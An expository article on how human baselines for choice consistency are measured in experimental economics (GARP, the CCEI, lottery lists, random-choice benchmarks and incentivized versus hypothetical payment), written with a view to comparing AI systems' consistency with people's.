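# Human baselines for choice consistency: real stakes, hypothetical questions, sample selection and the comparison with AI systems

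## What a human consistency baseline measures

Choice consistency is the degree to which a set of choices could come from a single, stable ranking of the options by preference. Economists measure it by giving people a series of small decisions, usually about money, and checking whether their choices contradict one another. Researchers now give AI systems the same decisions and compare the results with a human baseline, which is the score people reached on the same task. A claim that an AI system chooses more consistently than people therefore depends as much on the human score as on the AI system's.

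The human baseline varies a lot between studies. Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, tested a representative sample of Dutch adults, who averaged 0.881 on a widely used consistency scale from 0 to 1. Choi, Fisman and colleagues (2007), in *Consistency and Heterogeneity of Individual Behavior under Uncertainty*, ran nearly the same experiment on students and staff at the University of California, Berkeley, who averaged 0.954. An AI system that scored 0.96 would be far above the Dutch average but only slightly above the Berkeley average. The Berkeley group also had the harder test, with 50 decisions rather than 25. Both groups' earnings depended on their choices. People who answered the same questions for no pay or a fixed sum would provide a third baseline, which could differ from both.

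### Payment

A choice is hypothetical if its stated outcome will not be delivered, as when a person says which gamble they would take but never plays it. A choice is incentivized if the chooser receives its outcome, or may receive it. A flat fee is a payment for taking part that does not depend on the choices made, so participants can be paid and still make only hypothetical choices. Experimental economists have long treated incentives as nearly compulsory. In *Experimental methods*, Gneezy counts incentives and the ban on deceiving participants among the field's founding norms, and asks how well those norms hold up now that so many experiments run online.

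Paying participants for each of 50 decisions can make their choices depend on one another. Participants who think the early rounds went well may take more risks later, and some may spread bets across rounds so that one offsets another. Charness, Gneezy and Halladay (2016), in *Experimental methods*, describe the usual solution, which is to pay for only some of the decisions and raise the amounts to make up for the lower chance that any one counts. Most often, the experimenter pays for exactly one. Azrieli, Chambers and Healy (2014), in *Incentives in Experiments*, give the example of rolling a die and, if it lands on r, giving the participant whatever they chose in problem r. Since any decision might be the one that counts, the participant has a reason to treat each as if it were the only one.

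The Dutch participants read in their instructions that the computer would draw a number from 1 to 25 and pay out that round, at four points to the euro. At Berkeley, participants received a $5 fee plus their earnings from one of 50 rounds, and earnings averaged about $19. That is roughly 38 cents of expected earnings per decision, and the difference between a careful and a careless answer was worth even less, so the incentives in an "incentivized" study can be very small.

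### Repeated questions and lottery lists

The simplest way to score consistency is to ask the same question twice and see whether the answer changes. Csermely and Rabas (2017), in *How to reveal people's preferences*, gave 96 participants in Vienna nine lists of gambles, then repeated three of the lists without telling them. A changed answer may come from carelessness, or from liking both options equally and having no reason to pick the same one each time. The test also can't show that answers come from anything like a preference, because a program that always returns the same output for the same input passes perfectly with or without one.

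Lottery lists provide another test of consistency. Each row offers a choice between a left-hand and a right-hand option, and the right-hand option becomes more attractive with each row. Charles Holt and Susan Laury published the best-known version in 2002, with ten pairs of lotteries. Suppose the left-hand lottery pays $10 or $8 and the right-hand lottery pays $19 or $1. The better prize in each has a 10 percent chance in row 1, a 20 percent chance in row 2, and so on down to row 10, where it is certain. The left-hand lottery pays more on average through row 4 ($8.80 against $8.20), and the right-hand one pays more from row 5 ($10.00 against $9.00). Someone who cares only about the average payoff therefore switches to the right-hand lottery at row 5, while a cautious person switches later.

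A consistent participant switches from the left-hand lottery to the right-hand one at most once, whichever row that happens in. A person who chooses right in row 5, left in row 6 and right again in row 7 has turned down the right-hand lottery just after its odds improved. This is called multiple switching, and researchers usually report the share of participants who do it. A person who flips a coin for each row has about a 1 percent chance of producing a clean list, because only 11 of the 1,024 possible patterns of ten answers run from left to right with at most one switch. But a person who picks a single row at random and switches there always produces a clean list, so the measure doesn't detect this kind of arbitrary choice.

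A baseline can also show perfect consistency because the study design rules out inconsistency. Csermely and Rabas asked participants to name the row in which they wanted to switch, because the alternative was more than 100 monotonous choices per person. That design is reasonable for measuring attitudes to risk, but nobody could switch twice, so the study can't provide a human baseline for multiple switching.

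### Budget choices, GARP and the CCEI

The Berkeley and Dutch scores come from a richer task. In each round, the participant sees a line on a screen, and each point on the line is a way of splitting tokens between two accounts. After the participant picks a point, the computer selects one account at random, and only the tokens in that account count. The slope of the line sets the relative price of tokens in the two accounts, and it changes every round.

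Write xⁱ for the bundle that a person buys at prices pⁱ, and pⁱ·xⁱ for its cost.

- xⁱ is *directly revealed preferred* to xʲ if pⁱ·xⁱ ≥ pⁱ·xʲ. The person could have afforded xʲ and took xⁱ.
- xⁱ is *revealed preferred* to xʲ if a chain of such direct comparisons leads from xⁱ to xʲ.
- The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) holds if, whenever xⁱ is revealed preferred to xʲ, pʲ·xʲ ≤ pʲ·xⁱ. When the person bought xʲ, in other words, xⁱ did not cost less.

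The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite set of budget choices satisfies GARP if and only if some continuous, increasing and concave utility function could have produced all of them. GARP therefore tests whether a single ranking can explain a person's choices, whatever that person likes.

Here is a violation, with a budget of 100 in both rounds:

| Prices | Bundle bought | Its cost | The other bundle | What that would have cost |
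|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | (30, 35) | 100 | (40, 20) | 80 |
| (2, 1) | (40, 20) | 100 | (30, 35) | 95 |

In the first round, the person chose (30, 35) when they could have had (40, 20) with 20 left over. In the second, they chose (40, 20) when they could have had (30, 35) with 5 left over. Each bundle is therefore revealed preferred to the other, which is inconsistent with any single ranking.

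A set of choices either satisfies GARP or violates it, and almost everyone who makes dozens of choices violates it at least once. Afriat's critical cost efficiency index (CCEI) measures how severe the violations are. It weakens the first definition using a number e between 0 and 1, so that xⁱ beats xʲ directly only if e·pⁱ·xⁱ ≥ pⁱ·xʲ. At e = 0.9, choosing a bundle that costs 100 shows a direct preference only over bundles that cost 90 or less at the same prices. The CCEI is the largest e at which no violation remains (strictly, the supremum of such values).

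In the example, the second-round comparison rests on a bundle that cost 95, so it drops out once e falls below 0.95. The first-round comparison would hold down to 0.80, but the cycle needs both comparisons, so the CCEI is 0.95. This is the larger of the two ratios because the index breaks a cycle at the comparison where the person gave up least. When there are many cycles, each breaks in this way, and the one that requires the lowest e to break sets the score.

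A CCEI of 0.95 means that some utility function ranks each chosen bundle above any bundle more than 5 percent cheaper (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*). The paper also describes three other indices, which give quite different results for the same two purchases. The first measures the largest consistent subset of the choices, which is one out of two, or 50 percent. The second measures how much a trader could extract by exploiting the cycle, which is 25 out of the 200 spent, or 12.5 percent. The third measures the cost of breaking the cycle at its cheapest link, which is 5 out of 200, or 2.5 percent. One large mistake can lower the CCEI more than many small ones, so two people with equal scores may have made very different mistakes.

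### What random choice would score

Whether the hypothetical machine's 0.96 is high depends on what a chooser with no preferences would score on the same budgets. The standard check, which the economist Stephen Bronars proposed in 1987, is to simulate choosers who pick a random point on each budget line. Choi and colleagues ran 25,000 of these through the Berkeley task. They averaged 0.60, all of them violated GARP, and only 12 scored above 0.90, so luck does not explain the Berkeley participants' 0.954.

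With fewer budgets, random choosers are more likely to look consistent. In a ten-round version of the same simulation, 20.2 percent of the random choosers satisfied GARP perfectly and half scored above 0.90. Choi, Fisman and colleagues show in *Revealing Preferences Graphically* that random scores fall as the number of budgets rises from 5 to 50. Hammond and Traub (2012), in *A Three-Stage Experimental Test of Revealed Preference*, consider the extreme case of two budget lines that cross. If the first choice is on the side where a violation is possible, a random second choice still passes 56 percent of the time, and 78 percent of the time if the experimenter accepts any efficiency above 0.9.

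The budget lines also have to cross near the points people choose. If one line lies wholly inside another, no pair of choices can violate GARP, so everybody passes (Andreoni, Gillen and Harbaugh, 2013, *The Power of Revealed Preference Tests*). Lines that cross far from where people choose are nearly as useless. The same paper computed the random benchmark for two experiments, one on generosity and one on risky gains. Random choices gave average CCEIs of 0.88 and 0.82, while the participants averaged 0.998 and 0.98. Raw CCEIs can't be compared across different sets of budgets. Random choosers on the generosity budgets score as high as Dutch adults did on theirs, but this doesn't mean the Dutch chose at random, because random choosers on the Dutch budgets averaged 0.659, according to the online appendix to *Who Is (More) Rational?*

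A benchmark based on random choice doesn't seem to carry over from one study to another. In the Berkeley paper, 4.3 percent of random choosers are perfectly consistent over 25 rounds, but in the Dutch appendix none are, even though the task should be the same. Anyone comparing an AI system with people would do better to rerun the simulation on the exact budgets in use than to borrow a figure from another study.

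Design differences like these partly explain why, according to Hammond and Traub, the share of people who satisfied GARP in earlier experiments ranged from under 10 percent to nearly 100 percent. They deliberately made their own test hard by basing later budget lines on the participant's earlier choices. Each round had up to three stages, and the third-stage line ran through the two bundles that the participant had picked in the first two stages. Only 49 percent of choices by their 41 students passed.

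Uniformly random choice is a weak benchmark because hardly anyone chooses that way. Andreoni and colleagues suggest drawing simulated participants' choices from the pooled choices of real ones, so that the test reflects where people actually choose. Hjertstrand (2019), in *Power Against Random Expenditure Allocation for Revealed Preference Tests*, randomizes only part of the spending. Another option is to simulate people who have a utility function U but make mistakes. In the version that Choi and colleagues use, the probability of choosing a bundle x is proportional to e^(γU(x)), where e is here the base of natural logarithms and γ measures precision. At γ = 0 choice is random, and when γ is large the simulated person almost always chooses the best bundle. This gives a rough estimate of how much error would produce a given score, which is more informative than knowing that the score is better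 than random choice would produce.

### Consistent and foolish

Someone who puts every token into the same account, whatever the prices, scores a perfect 1, because the choices fit a utility function that values only that account. But the two accounts are equally likely to pay. On many budgets, this person is therefore buying the expensive tokens when the cheap ones offer more money at the same odds, which no attitude to risk justifies.

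In their Dutch study, Choi and colleagues detect this problem by adding to each person's data a copy with the two accounts swapped, then recomputing the index. At the prices in the worked example, a person who always picks the first account buys (100, 0) and then (50, 0), and scores 1. With the swapped choices added, the score falls to 0.5. Across the whole Dutch sample, the average dropped from 0.881 to 0.733. Only 29 of the 1,182 participants chose the same end of the budget line almost every time, so most of the drop came from people who occasionally bought too much of the more expensive account.

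The same paper notes that people may reach consistency by adopting a simple rule because the problem is too complicated. The ranking inferred from their choices may then differ from the one they hold. This concern applies at least as strongly to a machine, which can follow a fixed rule without effort.

### Noise, systematic violations and tastes

A low score can come from noise, which is random variation in answers to the same or equivalent questions, caused for example by a misclick or an arithmetic error. It can also come from systematic violations, which break a consistency rule in the same direction across people or repetitions, as when the wording of an offer reliably pushes choices one way. The CCEI does not distinguish between the two. Repeating the questions can partly separate them, because noise averages out over many answers while systematic violations remain.

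Csermely and Rabas calibrated their nine lists so that, on standard assumptions, a person with one stable attitude to risk would switch at the same row in each. Most participants looked strongly risk-loving in a list that set a sure payment against a gamble with changing odds. The same group mostly looked risk-averse in another list, where both options were gambles and the top prize changed. The order of the lists did not explain the difference, and random error would not have moved so many people in the same direction.

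An AI system could give the same answer every time it saw a question, and so have no noise, while its answers changed with the question's format just as people's do. It would score higher than people on repeated questions. It might well score higher on the CCEI too, because a budget task keeps one format throughout and a bias can shift every answer together without violating GARP.

Consistency is also separate from what a person prefers. A participant who always splits the tokens evenly is extremely cautious, and one who always buys the cheaper account is indifferent to risk, but both score 1. Among the Dutch participants, the correlation between the CCEI and willingness to take risks was 0.113, which the authors treat as effectively none. Payment can also change preferences without changing consistency. In *Shall we pay all?*, Clot, Grolleau and Ibanez (2018) had people divide money with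 a stranger. When the money was hypothetical, far fewer people kept it all and far more split it equally. Payment therefore affected how people divided the money, but this result doesn't show whether it made their choices more consistent.

Even a well-built consistency score may reflect the task more than the person. Chen and colleagues scored the consistency of two years of meat and vegetable purchases by 1,055 supermarket customers in southern China, then gave the same customers 22 Berkeley-style budget choices. The two sets of scores were uncorrelated. In a second experiment, scores on risk, generosity and food tasks correlated moderately with one another. Consistency therefore carries over to some extent between experimental tasks, but it does not seem to carry over to supermarket shopping, so a human baseline from one budget task applies only to that task.

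## What ordinary payment changes compared with no payment

Economists usually pay participants according to what they choose, while psychologists often pay a flat fee and ask about hypothetical outcomes. If the two procedures led to different consistency scores, a human baseline would depend partly on which discipline collected it. In risk tasks with ordinary stakes, from a few euros to a few tens of euros, researchers who compared the procedures directly found little difference in average choices or inconsistency. Most of them did not test for systematic violations, so they learned much less about those.

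### Why economists pay by outcome

The economist Vernon Smith set out the theory of induced value in 1976. To test a theory of markets, an experimenter needs to know what participants want, and can arrange this by attaching money to their actions. Participants must prefer more money to less (monotonicity), their earnings must depend on what they do (salience), and those earnings must outweigh their other motives, such as boredom or a wish to please the experimenter (dominance). A flat fee fails on salience because participants' choices don't change it. Smith accepted that simple experiments often work with imaginary profits, but thought the value participants place on such profits was likely to be "weak, erratic, and easily dominated by transactions costs" (quoted by Gneezy).

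Induced value suits market experiments, in which the experimenter can decide that a token is worth $3 to one buyer and $5 to another. It suits preference measurement less well, because the experimenter wants to learn what someone already prefers, such as a sure $10 or a gamble. The argument for paying participants in these studies is instead that payment encourages effort and honesty.

Smith and James Walker argued in 1993 that thinking takes effort, and that people will do more of it when a careful answer earns more. They reviewed 31 experiments and found that higher rewards moved average behavior closer to the theoretical prediction and reduced the scatter around it. In 2001, the psychologist Ralph Hertwig and the economist Andreas Ortmann reviewed 186 studies from a leading journal on decision making and similarly concluded that payment often brings decisions closer to the normative standard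 and can greatly reduce variability. But only ten of those studies had compared payment with no payment, and five of the ten found no significant main effect.

The evidence that payment reduces noise is also weaker than it sounds. Fitzgerald (2024), in *Identifying the Impact of Hypothetical Stakes on Experimental Outcomes and Treatment Effects*, points out that the older studies measured noise in different ways and typically reported a change in variance without a standard error. Some of the reductions may therefore be due to chance.

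### Why others doubt that payment helps

Colin Camerer and Robin Hogarth reviewed 74 experiments in 1999. The most common result was that payment had no effect on average performance, although it often moved answers closer to the optimum. Payment seemed to affect recall, probability judgments and clerical work, but not choices between risky gambles, according to the summary in *To pay or not to pay* (Brañas-Garza, Estepa-Mohedano and colleagues, 2021). Fitzgerald re-examined the 36 studies in Camerer and Hogarth's review that compared hypothetical with real stakes, and found that the typical value of at least one outcome changed in 26 of them. Both findings can be right, because a study may measure several outcomes and a change need not be an improvement.

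Gneezy goes further and argues that payment can do harm. Small payments can crowd out other motives. In an experiment he and Aldo Rustichini published in 2000, people who earned a small sum for answering IQ-test questions did worse than people who earned nothing. Very large payments can make people perform worse by putting them under pressure, as Dan Ariely and colleagues found in 2009 with tasks that drew on memory, creativity and motor skill.

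Payment rules can also confuse people. In 2022, David Danz and colleagues tested a popular rule that rewards participants for stating their beliefs accurately. The participants knew the true probability, so an honest report required no calculation. When the experimenters explained the payments in detail, error rates rose above 40 percent, and only 15 percent of participants consistently told the truth. People were most truthful when the experimenters left out the numbers. Hackethal, Kirchler and colleagues (2020), in *On the (Ir)Relevance of Monetary Incentives in Risk Preference Elicitation Experiments*, cite Daniel Read's 2005 paper on monetary incentives for the related concern that complicated payoff formulas make an experiment harder to follow and the choices less realistic.

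Experiments described as "incentivized" can use different payment rules, and the rule can affect the results. In 2015, James Cox and colleagues gave people identical decisions under nine payment rules and found that measured risk preferences differed substantially between rules.

The experiments on crowding out and choking used tasks with right answers. Preference questions have none, but two choices between lotteries can still contradict each other, and a person who reads every row of a list carefully is less likely to make contradictory choices. Extra effort could therefore improve consistency, as long as people don't spend it all on understanding the payment rule.

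### How stakes can reduce noise and sharpen a bias

Economists often describe noisy choice between two options with the logit model:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−λΔU))

Here P is the probability of choosing option X over option Y, ΔU is how much better X is for the person, and λ is how sensitive the person's choices are to that difference, like the precision parameter γ in the simulated budget choices. Choice is random when λΔU is 0.

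If λΔU = 1, the probability P that the person picks X is 73 percent. If they answer the same question twice, with independent errors, the chance that the answers disagree is 2P(1 − P), or 39 percent. Doubling the stakes, so that λΔU = 2, raises P to 88 percent and lowers the disagreement rate to 21 percent. This illustrates the economists' case, because the person's choices have become more consistent even though their preference hasn't changed.

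By the same arithmetic, higher stakes make choices less consistent when two equivalent questions push a person towards opposite answers. Suppose an experimenter describes one gamble in two ways. The first wording draws a person towards the gamble with a strength of 1, and the second draws them away from it with a strength of 1. Taking the gamble under the first wording and refusing it under the second is a systematic violation. Its probability is P², which is 53 percent at the original stakes and 78 percent at double the stakes.

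| λΔU | Chooses the favored option | Same question twice: answers differ | Opposite pulls: expected violation | Opposite pulls: reverse violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 39% | 53% | 7% |
| 2 | 88% | 21% | 78% | 1% |

So raising the stakes could make people look more consistent when they answer one question twice but less consistent when they answer two versions of it. The last column gives a way to tell the two situations apart. Noise alone would produce violations equally often in both directions, whereas a bias produces many more in one direction, and higher stakes increase this imbalance.

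These figures depend on strong assumptions, including that the value of money rises in proportion to the amount, so that doubling the money doubles ΔU. If value rises with the square root of the amount, ΔU grows by a factor of 1.41 and the disagreement rate falls only to 31 percent. If value rises with the logarithm of the amount, doubling the money adds the same utility to both options, so ΔU doesn't change and higher stakes don't make choices more consistent.

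The pull of the wording also has to grow with the money. A pull of fixed size, such as a slight preference for the option listed first, would matter less as the stakes rose. Payment might also increase attention, which could raise λ or help people notice that the two questions are the same. The model allows all of these outcomes, so only experiments can show which occurs.

People who earn a flat fee choose far more consistently than the model, taken literally, predicts, as the largest of the direct comparisons shows. Their choices don't affect their pay, so if they cared only about their earnings, ΔU would be 0 and every answer would be a coin flip. About 98 percent of them would then switch more than once in a ten-row lottery list.

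### Investors, professionals and students

Hackethal and colleagues ran their experiment online in April and May 2020. The main comparison included 1,480 people: 821 private investors who were clients of a large German bank, 244 finance professionals, and 415 students at the University of Innsbruck. The researchers randomly assigned participants to two groups. One group received a flat fee (€12 for investors and professionals, €3 for students) and read that the outcomes of their choices were hypothetical. The other received the same fee plus the outcome of one randomly selected task.

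Everyone completed four standard measures of risk taking. The amounts below are for investors and professionals, and the students' amounts were a quarter as large.

- **Staircase.** The person chooses between a sure €24 and an even chance of €45 or nothing. The sure amount then goes up if they took the gamble and down if they didn't. Four such choices narrow down the certainty equivalent, which is the sure amount that the person values as much as the gamble.
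- **Gamble menu.** The person picks one of six gambles with even odds, from a safe €21 to a gamble that pays either €52 or €2.
- **Lottery list.** This is Holt and Laury's ten-row list, with free choice in every row, so that multiple switching is possible.
- **Investment.** The person receives €24 and decides how much to put into a project that returns either 2.5 times the investment or nothing, with equal probability.

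Four tasks in three groups give 12 comparisons of average risk taking, and payment made no significant difference in ten of them. In the other two, both from the lottery list, students and professionals took slightly less risk when payment depended on their choices. Each difference was 0.27 of a standard deviation, with p-values of 0.008 for students and 0.032 for professionals. Neither is significant after a Bonferroni correction for 12 tests, which requires a p-value below about 0.004, so chance could account for both.

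Payment didn't significantly change the standard deviation of answers in any task or group either, and people chose the most extreme answers about equally often with and without payment. Paid participants took longer over the whole experiment because they had more instructions to read. On the tasks themselves, the only significant difference in time was among professionals on the gamble menu, and it disappeared once the researchers controlled for outliers. Payment also didn't affect the dropout rate, which was under 3 percent among students and about 11 percent in each of the other groups.

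The lottery list gives the most direct evidence on choice consistency. About 15 percent of participants switched more than once. The rate varied by subject pool, from about 7 percent for both students and professionals to 23 percent for private investors, and was 13 percent for private investors with a college degree. Ordinary payment, compared with a flat fee, had no detectable effect on the rate in any group, although Holt and Laury had reported fewer multiple switchers with real payoffs. Hackethal and colleagues excluded multiple switchers when they computed average risk taking on this task, so those averages describe only participants who answered consistently.

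The study also measured consistency across the four tasks by calculating how far each person's risk taking was from the group average in each task, then how much those four differences varied. A person who is bold in one task and timid in another gets a high score. Payment didn't affect this score in any group. Removing the lottery list lowered it sharply, but removing any other task did not, so people seem to behave differently on the lottery list whether or not they are paid.

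Students paid according to their choices earned about €9 on average, while those on the flat fee received €3, so a difference in behavior could have come from the amount rather than the link between choices and pay. To check this, the researchers gave a third group a flat €9, and these students behaved almost exactly like the group that received €3. Six months later, the researchers invited the students back and switched their conditions. The 213 who returned, about half of those in the first round, showed no significant difference between their own paid and unpaid choices in any of the four tasks.

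The experiment could easily have missed a small effect on professionals' average risk taking. It had a 90 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.42 standard deviations among professionals, compared with 0.32 among students and 0.23 among private investors.

The result for multiple switching is less precise. If the 244 professionals split evenly between conditions and 7 percent of them switched more than once, the 95 percent margin of error on the difference between conditions would be about 6 percentage points. Payment could have cut the rate from 10 percent to 4 percent without the difference being statistically significant. The margin for private investors is also about 6 points, but 23 percent of them switched more than once, so a lack of payment can't explain most of their inconsistency. The authors add that their results may not hold for very high stakes, or for long and complex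 experiments in which tired participants might need a reason to keep concentrating.

### Spain, Nigeria and Honduras

Brañas-Garza and colleagues studied the same question among people with much less money and, in many cases, much less schooling. They shortened the lottery list to five rows and gave it to nearly 180 students in Seville, 360 parents in villages in northern Nigeria and 360 parents in a Honduran town. They randomly assigned each person to one of three conditions. Everyone received the outcome of their choices in the first, one person in ten did in the second, and nobody did in the third.

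| Share giving consistent answers | Everyone paid | One in ten paid | Nobody paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 82% | 86% | 87% |
| Nigeria | 98% | 94% | 97% |
| Honduras | 73% | 81% | 78% |

None of the differences from the unpaid group is significant. In Spain and Honduras, the unpaid group was about 5 points more consistent than the fully paid one, the opposite of what we would expect if payment made people more consistent by making them try harder. But these groups are small. In Honduras, the margin of error on the difference is about 11 points each way, so payment might have raised consistency somewhat or lowered it considerably. A five-row list is also easier to pass than a ten-row one, since someone who flipped a coin for each of the five rows would look consistent 19 percent of the time.

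The average number of safe choices was also similar with and without payment. Spanish students made 2.85 safe choices out of five when everyone was paid and 2.77 when nobody was. Equivalence tests check whether a difference is reliably smaller than a chosen limit, so a positive result is stronger evidence of similarity than a failure to detect a difference. With a limit of one safe choice, full payment and no payment were equivalent in all three countries. With a limit of half a choice, they were equivalent in Spain and Nigeria, but the Honduran result was inconclusive. The variance of the number of safe choices did not differ significantly between conditions in any country. Paid participants in Honduras took 15 to 20 seconds longer, but this effect was of borderline significance and did not come with better consistency.

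Many of the same researchers also studied patience. In *Paid and hypothetical time preferences are the same*, Brañas-Garza, Jorrat and colleagues (2020) asked people to choose between a smaller sum sooner and a larger one later. Ten questions offered money today or in one month, and ten offered money in one month or in seven. In the Spanish laboratory version, the choice was between €10 at the earlier date and an amount that rose from €10 to €16 at the later one.

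The authors used the answers to estimate a model in which a person values money arriving in t months at β·δ^t times its face value. β reflects a special preference for the present, and δ reflects ordinary impatience. In Nigeria, where 721 people took part, β averaged 0.742 and δ 0.929 in the fully paid group. Both averages differed by only about 0.003 without payment. The 120 Spanish students showed no significant difference either, but that sample was too small to establish equivalence on most measures.

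The only sign of extra noise without payment came from Nigeria, where the standard deviation of the number of patient choices for the long delays was 2.89 with full payment and 3.48 without it, about 21 percent higher. With that much extra variation, an unpaid study would need nearly 50 percent more participants to estimate the average as precisely. There was no such difference for the short delays. Among the Spanish students, the unpaid group varied slightly less than the paid one.

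The Nigerian result may not reflect the kind of noise that matters for a consistency baseline, because the figure measures how much people differed from one another and nobody answered the same question twice. Across all the Nigerian groups, 80 percent of participants chose the earlier money in all ten long-delay questions. The spread therefore depended heavily on the size of the remaining group, and a few additional patient participants would have raised both the average and the spread.

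No more than 3 percent of participants gave inconsistent answers in either block in any of the studies, and in Nigeria the figure was about 1 percent. Brañas-Garza and colleagues report these rates for each study as a whole, without separating paid from unpaid participants, but rates this low leave little room for payment to reduce inconsistency. In Nigeria, interviewers trained in how to avoid inconsistent answers read out the questions, so anyone comparing an AI system with that 1 percent would be using a human score that the interviewers had helped to produce.

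Paying one person in ten, a common way to save money, did not produce results halfway between full payment and none. In the Spanish risk experiment, students made fewer safe choices (2.33) under this scheme than under full payment or no payment. In the Nigerian patience experiment, it made people more patient over long delays than full payment did, and raised the spread by 27 percent. An online study of 637 participants, which had no fully paid group, also found more long-term patience with one-in-ten payment than with none, but no difference in spread. The authors advise researchers to pay everyone or no one.

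In the online study, the order of the tasks also affected unpaid participants' answers more than payment had affected answers in Spain or Nigeria. Those who had played some unrelated games first made about one more patient choice out of ten in the short-delay block.

### Equal averages can hide a change in a framing effect

Fitzgerald has a more basic objection. Studies like these compare average answers with and without payment, which is enough for measuring an average, such as the typical level of risk taking. But many experiments measure the difference between two treatments, and equal averages don't show that payment leaves that difference unchanged.

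The objection matters here because a framing effect is a difference of this kind, and so are most other systematic violations. Suppose that half the participants see a gamble described in terms of gains and half see the same gamble described in terms of losses:

| Share taking the gamble | Gain wording | Loss wording | Average | Framing effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid | 60% | 40% | 50% | 20 points |
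| Unpaid | 70% | 30% | 50% | 40 points |

A researcher who looked only at the averages would conclude that payment makes no difference, though in this invented example it halves the framing effect. In general, write the outcome as

Y = α + β₁D + β₂S + β₃(D × S) + error

where D is 1 for the loss wording and S is 1 for hypothetical stakes. (These βs have nothing to do with the one in the patience model.) The framing effect is β₁ with payment and β₁ + β₃ without it, so β₃ is the change that matters. If half the participants see each wording, a comparison of averages measures β₂ + ½β₃. In the example, β₂ is +10 points and β₃ is −20 points, which add up to exactly zero. No comparison of averages can recover β₃, however large the sample. The experimenter has to vary the wording and the payment in the same study.

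Fitzgerald found three experiments that had done something like this and reanalyzed their data. In the first, 348 people divided €5 with a stranger. The money started either in their own envelope, so that they had to give it away, or in the stranger's, so that they had to take it. People transferred about 9 percentage points more when the money was hypothetical, much as the participants in *Shall we pay all?* became more generous. Hypothetical stakes also moved the effect of the give wording by about 10 points in the opposite direction, but this estimate was not significant. Its standard error was 5 points, twice as large as that of the first.

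In the next experiment, people decided whether to buy yogurt, either in a virtual-reality supermarket or from pictures and labels. Hypothetical stakes raised purchases by 18 points and changed the effect of virtual reality by 5 points, with a standard error of 8. Answers were also less spread out when the stakes were hypothetical. Fitzgerald treats this as evidence against the view that payment reduces noise, but the spread of a yes-or-no answer depends only on the share of people who say yes, so it had to change when that share did.

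The last experiment tested anchoring, the tendency for an irrelevant number to influence an estimate. Participants compared an unknown quantity with a number built from their birth year and phone number, then estimated the quantity. The average estimate differed by about 6 points out of 100 between paid and unpaid questions, but the anchor's effect differed by only 0.02 points per point of the anchor (standard error 0.07). Of the three experiments, this one comes closest to testing whether ordinary payment removes a systematic violation, and the results give no sign that it does. However, the unpaid question always came first, so practice could have masked an effect of payment.

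In all three experiments, the change in the average differed from the change in the treatment effect, which supports Fitzgerald's point about method. However, none of the experiments shows that payment significantly changes a treatment effect. Fitzgerald's best example of such a change comes from a 2024 study of vaccination, in which Pol Campos-Mercade and colleagues found that an incentive based on donations made people less willing to say they would get vaccinated but more likely to do it.

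Fitzgerald concludes that economists should keep paying, at least for a random selection of choices. For a human consistency baseline, his argument implies that the results from Hackethal and colleagues support using unpaid participants to measure multiple switching on a list like theirs, but provide little evidence about susceptibility to framing. Their data contain a hint of the problem, since the lottery list was the only format in which payment seemed to reduce risk taking. If that result is real, payment changed the gap between formats.

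### Where hypothetical answers do diverge from real ones

Hypothetical questions are much less accurate when people state what they would pay for something. *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues, 2021) reports that, in statistical reviews of valuation studies, hypothetical questions change stated values by a factor of between 1.2 and 3.13. This gap between hypothetical and real answers is called hypothetical bias. The paper itself reviews choice experiments, in which people pick between products or policies with different features and prices. It found that the bias was common in studies of consumer goods and transport, often negligible in health, and mixed in environmental research.

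The gap tends to be larger where a generous answer makes the person look good. In one pair of experiments that Haghani and colleagues describe, people overstated what they would pay towards a wildlife campaign but not what they would pay for a voucher. In another study, the gap was significantly larger for planting trees in public spaces than for a private good. People have little reason to try to look good when choosing between two lotteries, which may be why payment matters much less there.

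An unpaid choice can still have stakes for the person who makes it. Christian Vossler and colleagues found that people can answer hypothetical questions about public goods truthfully if they believe their answers have more than a slight chance of influencing policy.

Berke, Mahari and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from an experiment crowdsourcing data from thousands of US Amazon users*, asked more than 6,000 people to share their purchase histories. They offered some people a real bonus of between 5 and 50 cents, and then asked people who refused to share whether they would accept various hypothetical amounts. Raising the bonus had six times as much effect on sharing when the money was real. Part of that gap may come from the design, since the hypothetical question went only to people who had just refused and were probably harder to persuade.

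Large errors of this kind don't necessarily make people less consistent. Someone who doubles every valuation will still rank the goods in the same order. Haghani and colleagues report a similar pattern in many studies, where people overstated their total willingness to pay and how often they would buy anything at all, but traded one feature against another at about the right rates once the researchers adjusted for differences in noise.

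A wish to appear consistent can even hide the bias. Olof Johansson-Stenman and Henrik Svedsäter found a smaller gap when the same people answered both hypothetical and real questions than when different people answered each kind, and suggested that participants were trying to make their two sets of answers match. A study that asks the same person paid and unpaid questions in one sitting may therefore understate the effect of payment. This was less of a risk in the Innsbruck follow-up because the sessions were six months apart, so few students would have remembered their earlier answers.

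## Whether large stakes remove systematic violations

Experiments usually pay small sums, so an economist can accept that these payments change little and still expect people to choose consistently when a decision matters a lot to them. Higher stakes plausibly reduce careless slips. They are less likely to remove systematic violations, because extra effort doesn't help someone who is using the wrong approach. Few researchers have tested this with large sums, because doing so is expensive, but experimenters have been trying to remove one systematic violation with money since the 1970s.

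### Preference reversals

People can express a preference between two gambles by picking one or by putting a price on each. Experimenters have compared these methods using pairs of gambles with similar average payoffs but very different risks. *The "Play-Out" Effect and Preference Reversals* (Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz, 2013) includes a pair in which the safer gamble pays 14 points with a probability of 33 in 36 and otherwise 2, while the riskier gamble pays 40 points with a probability of 9 in 36 and otherwise 4. Both are worth 13 points on average. The same person picks one gamble from the pair in the choice task and states a selling price for each gamble separately in the pricing task. Anyone who picks the safer gamble but asks more for the riskier one has ranked each above the other, which is a preference reversal.

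The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported the effect in 1971. In their first experiment, which used hypothetical gambles, 46 percent of 1,038 comparisons were reversals, and almost all went the same way. People who picked the safer gamble put a higher price on the riskier one 83 percent of the time. The opposite reversal followed only 6 percent of choices of the riskier gamble.

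Grether and Plott (1979), in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, found that real money did not stop preference reversals, although they described their experiments as an attempt to "discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". Real money should have stopped the reversals if people made them because they didn't bother to think about imaginary gambles. In Berg and colleagues' tabulation of one of the paid experiments, 35 percent of 262 comparisons were still reversals. People reversed after 73 percent of safe picks but only 13 percent of risky ones.

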